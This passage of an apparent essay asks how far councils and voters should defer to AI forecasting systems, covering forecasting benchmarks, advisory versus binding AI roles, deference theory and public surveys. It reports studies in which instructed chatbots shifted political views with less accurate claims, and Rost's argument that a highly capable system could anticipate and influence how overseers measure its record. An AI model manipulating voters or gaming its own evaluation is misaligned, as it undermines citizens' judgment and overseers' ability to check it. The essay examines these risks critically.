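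Exempting the night workers saves them £3.6 million a year and gives up three lives, or £1.2 million per life. Whether that is a fair exchange is a question of value, which counting cars or deaths can't settle. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that no established science determines what goal to optimise when using AI to run societies.

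### How well AI forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is essentially:

100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

Here *b* is the probability the bots gave to what happened, and *h* is the probability the humans gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which is like giving 57% to an event when the professionals gave it 70%. In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

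By summer the average was −0.26, which is like giving a probability of 69.8% instead of 70%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for this gap, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI systems have also done well in other forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison relied on extrapolation because its human forecasts dated from 2024. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and machines, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according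 to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, and AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

These contests use questions whose answers will soon be known. In spring, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

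Writing research papers is very different from advising a council, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. But their reviewers could recognise a bad paper, whereas experts who disagree about what the night workers deserve may also disagree about which advice is bad. An AI's good record of forecasting traffic is therefore strong evidence that it will be right about next June's traffic, weaker evidence that it will be right about the twelve deaths, and hardly any evidence that it will be right about the exemption.

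### AI as an adviser

If the system only advises and the council decides, most of a patient's protections carry over. Nadine Montgomery's doctor should have told her about a caesarean section, and the system should likewise show the council the exemption even if it ranks the full charge first. Under the *McCulloch* rule, a doctor may leave out treatments she reasonably considers unsuitable. If an AI developer had the same discretion, one design choice could hide an option from a whole city.

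A second opinion is also easy to get, since the council can put the question to another system. But systems built on the same model may repeat the same mistake, and consulting more systems does not necessarily help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots. The council would do better to consult a few systems with good records from different developers.

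A citizen can also reject the advice without giving reasons, because nobody may make her explain her vote. But if councillors reject the charge, they owe an explanation to the people who will die as a result, about twelve a year, and to their families. C owed her doctors no explanation, because the life at risk was her own.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it, and judges had to receive warnings about its limitations. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) thinks this arrangement can work while judges can still reach an independent view, but doubts that it would survive a very large gap in ability between judges and the systems advising them.

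An adviser can also have a lot of influence without formal power. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In a study in *Nature* the same year, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

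The researchers had told these chatbots to persuade, so an ordinary AI adviser may not change votes this much, but its owner could tell it to persuade too. A voter who has seen a system forecast traffic correctly for years might also trust its opinion of the exemption, although accurate traffic forecasts are not evidence that this opinion is sound.

Some governments already use AI as an adviser. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. More commonly, officials use AI to summarise public comments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But Weinberg warns that summaries tend to lose uncommon views, and that public bodies routinely give up their rights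 to audit the software or use those rights badly. A council that read only the summary might never learn, for example, that night workers had objected to a charge.

### A power to delay or demand reasons

The council could give the system a little more power. Suppose the councillors plan to reject the charge because they expect drivers to switch to side streets near schools, but the system estimates only a 10% chance of this. A rule could require the council to wait eight weeks and publish a reply before voting. The council could then vote however it liked.

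The European Union has a similar procedure for human objectors. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law concerns something better left to member states. If the objections carry at least a third of the parliaments' votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may keep it unchanged. Rost describes how twelve parliaments used this "yellow card" in 2012 against a proposal on workers' right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but attributed this to a lack of support among national governments. Most of the parliaments' objections concerned the merits of the proposal rather than which level of government should handle it. The operators of an AI system with the power to question forecasts might likewise use that power against policies they simply disliked.

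This power resembles Feinberg's idea that someone may briefly hold a person back to check that a dangerous choice is voluntary. The council still makes the decision, and it can use the delay to get a second opinion. A patient may refuse treatment without giving a reason, but it is fair for this rule to require one from the council because the council is deciding for other people.

Delay can harm other people too. If the council wanted to *introduce* the charge and the system's objection held it up for eight weeks, almost two people would die in the meantime (12 × 8/52 ≈ 1.8). Repeated objections could amount to a veto. The system should therefore be able to object only once to each proposal, and only to factual claims that somebody can later check. The council should be able to skip the delay in an emergency.

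### When the system's decision binds

If the system's choice becomes law and it chooses to charge everyone, the city can still publish the alternatives, but residents cannot choose one, and a second opinion helps only if somebody has the power to act on it. A driver who doesn't mind dirty air cannot refuse to pay for that reason, because his neighbours have to breathe it too.

Harm to a citizen's neighbours can justify making him pay, as the risk of smallpox justified fining Henning Jacobson for refusing vaccination. That does not mean an AI system should choose the rule. The Cambridge board of health could order Jacobson to be vaccinated only because elected legislators had given it that power.

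Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss AI systems that combine many people's opinions into one statement of what the public wants. They think such systems can help citizens understand one another, but that making the results binding would be "profoundly disempowering". Voters can see that each ballot counts once, but they can't see how a language model weighs thousands of comments, and they can't hold it morally responsible as they can a politician. And if people came to think its judgement was better than everyone else's, nobody would seem qualified to overrule it.

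Central banks are an awkward example for this view, because they make decisions that bind everyone but that few voters understand. Rost explains why democracies can still control the banks. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question a bank's governors and appoint new ones, so if one check is weak, the others may still work. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance.

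AI systems that forecast about as well as professionals have not created a gap that large, at least in forecasting. A council might therefore safely give such a system a narrow binding task, such as adjusting the charge between £5 and £15 each day to keep pollution below a limit the council has set. The councillors could check the air quality, change the limit or switch the system off.

Keeping the task narrow is harder. Rost describes three ways it could grow. Legislators may hand over more decisions because the early ones went well. A crisis may push the system beyond its mandate. The boundaries may also be vague from the start, for instance because the charge affects bus use and bus timetables affect when schools can open.

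Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish authority from coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat restricts what its user can do with it, but doesn't command her to do anything. If this restriction is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's rules are coercing her. But she isn't coerced if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several AIs with different values available.

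A voter who dislikes one adviser's assumptions can try another, just as a shopper can choose a different product, but a city can have only one binding congestion charge, and every driver must pay it.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. But it was not entirely clear who held the power. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a company that lost a contract would still have had a human official to blame.

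### Agreeing on an adviser but not on values

Viehoff argued that an expert has political authority only if citizens can identify her well enough and most of them have reason to obey the same person. AI makes the first condition, identifiability, easier to meet for forecasts. Ruth and Tom, who disagreed about assisted dying, could read the same table of scores and agree on which system predicts hospital waiting times best. The table would need to cover questions like the ones they cared about, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the questions and score the answers.

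A public record could also satisfy the convergence condition for forecasts by giving most citizens reason to believe the same system. But believing the same forecast does not commit them to the same policy. Suppose Amina, whose son has asthma, and Daniel, who drives to a night job cleaning offices, both accept every figure in the table. Amina wants the full charge because it saves three more lives, while Daniel wants the exemption because he thinks the poorest workers should not pay for cleaner air.

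The system might settle this by giving some weight to both views. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one such rule, *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which scores each option under every moral view and weights each score by the probability that the view is correct.

Suppose Amina's view counts each life as worth £2 million and every pound equally. Leaving aside how the council spends the money, the full charge is then better than the exemption by 3 × £2 million − £3.6 million = £2.4 million. Daniel's view counts each pound taken from a low-paid worker three times, so the exemption is better by £10.8 million − £6 million = £4.8 million. If *c* is the probability that Amina's view is right and 1 − *c* the probability that Daniel's is, the rule favours the full charge when:

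2.4*c* > 4.8(1 − *c*)

That means *c* must be above 2/3. The calculation shows exactly what the dispute depends on, but nobody can work out *c* from a forecasting record, and Amina and Daniel will probably disagree about it too. The rule also assumes that their views can be measured on the same scale, and whoever sets these numbers decides whose values the advice will serve.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

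Philosophers disagree about how far people should defer to AI, even on purely factual questions. According to *AI preemptionism*, a user who recognises that a system is more reliable than she is should replace her own reasons with its answer. Lange (2025) instead defends the *total evidence view* in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that she should treat the answer as strong evidence and combine it with what she already knows.

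The best argument for replacement is based on track records. Suppose a system is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a citizen about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on about 42 of every 100 questions, and the system would be right on about 36 of those. If she overrode the system on a random fifth of their disagreements, she would be right 84% of the time, compared with 90% if she always deferred to it.

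But she might have a reason to override it. Suppose the system forecasts that few people will drive at night once the charge begins, but Daniel knows from a friend at the depot that the night bus service is about to end. He can infer little from the system's track record about a case in which it lacks the crucial fact. Lange also worries that opaque systems look infallible, and that experts who always defer to them will lose the skill to notice mistakes.

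He proposes that users defer by default to a system that has earned it, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question falls outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system probably did not consider.

This is more sensible than replacement, but the fourth exception is easy to abuse because almost anyone can persuade himself that he knows something special. As Lange suggests, Daniel can test his evidence by telling the system about the bus and seeing whether the forecast changes. He could also record the times he overrode it. If he was right in fewer than half of those yes-or-no cases, he should defer more.

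In politics, the two positions are closer than they seem. Daniel could accept all the system's forecasts about traffic and deaths and still vote for the exemption, because his reason for wanting it is not a forecast.

### Is there a duty to heed accurate advice?

The strongest case for such a duty starts from the harm voters and officials can do to others. A councillor already has a duty not to let people die through carelessness. Suppose a system with an excellent record forecasts that twelve people a year will die without a charge. If she votes against the charge without reading the forecast, she wrongs the people who will die. The doctor on Viehoff's plane could direct the other passengers for a similar reason.

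The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. People can check this by looking at the results, without understanding the authority's reasoning. Some political theorists go further and judge institutions by whether they produce just outcomes. Rost calls this the strongest case for government by AI and says nobody should dismiss it.

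The argument establishes a duty to take accurate forecasts seriously, especially for officials. But the councillor owes that duty to the people her vote affects, not to the system. Similarly, a driver who ignores a flood warning and drowns his passenger has wronged the passenger, not the forecaster. The councillor can fulfil her duty and still vote for the exemption, as long as she weighs the three additional deaths first. A duty to obey the system would also require its ranking of the options to be right, which its forecasting record cannot show.

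Rost adds that judging AI systems by their results would get harder as the systems improved. Judging any authority this way requires a measure of success and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. A system much more capable than its overseers could predict how they would measure its record and influence the measurements. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the measure still captured what people cared about. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it.

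One might object that he judges AI by democratic standards that only humans could meet. He replies that his tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks mostly meet his standard for accountability. This reply is reasonable for the tests based on checking results, but less convincing for the requirement that citizens be able to follow the reasoning, since someone who cares only about outcomes never accepted that requirement.

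### What people want from AI in politics

The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in Round 9 of its Global Dialogues. When asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

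These answers are compatible, because a person can believe AI would decide better and still not want it to rule, much as C could accept her doctors' prognosis and still refuse dialysis. One widely endorsed explanation was that humans should decide because the decisions affect them and not the AI. But that doesn't settle which humans should decide, because Amina's and Daniel's votes each affect them both.

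When the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents how they would most like their communities to make decisions, 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. Such a report would help Daniel, but if each report covered only the recipient's household, Amina might never learn what the charge would cost him.

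The Collective Intelligence Project does not present the survey as a representative poll of any country. It recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 67% of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more active online than the general population. Older people and those who rarely go online might be more wary of AI or have less faith in their elected representatives, so the worldwide figures could be higher or lower. Many respondents may also have found it hard to imagine an AI that really was more accurate, so some of the 65.8% may have been rejecting a system they expected to make mistakes.
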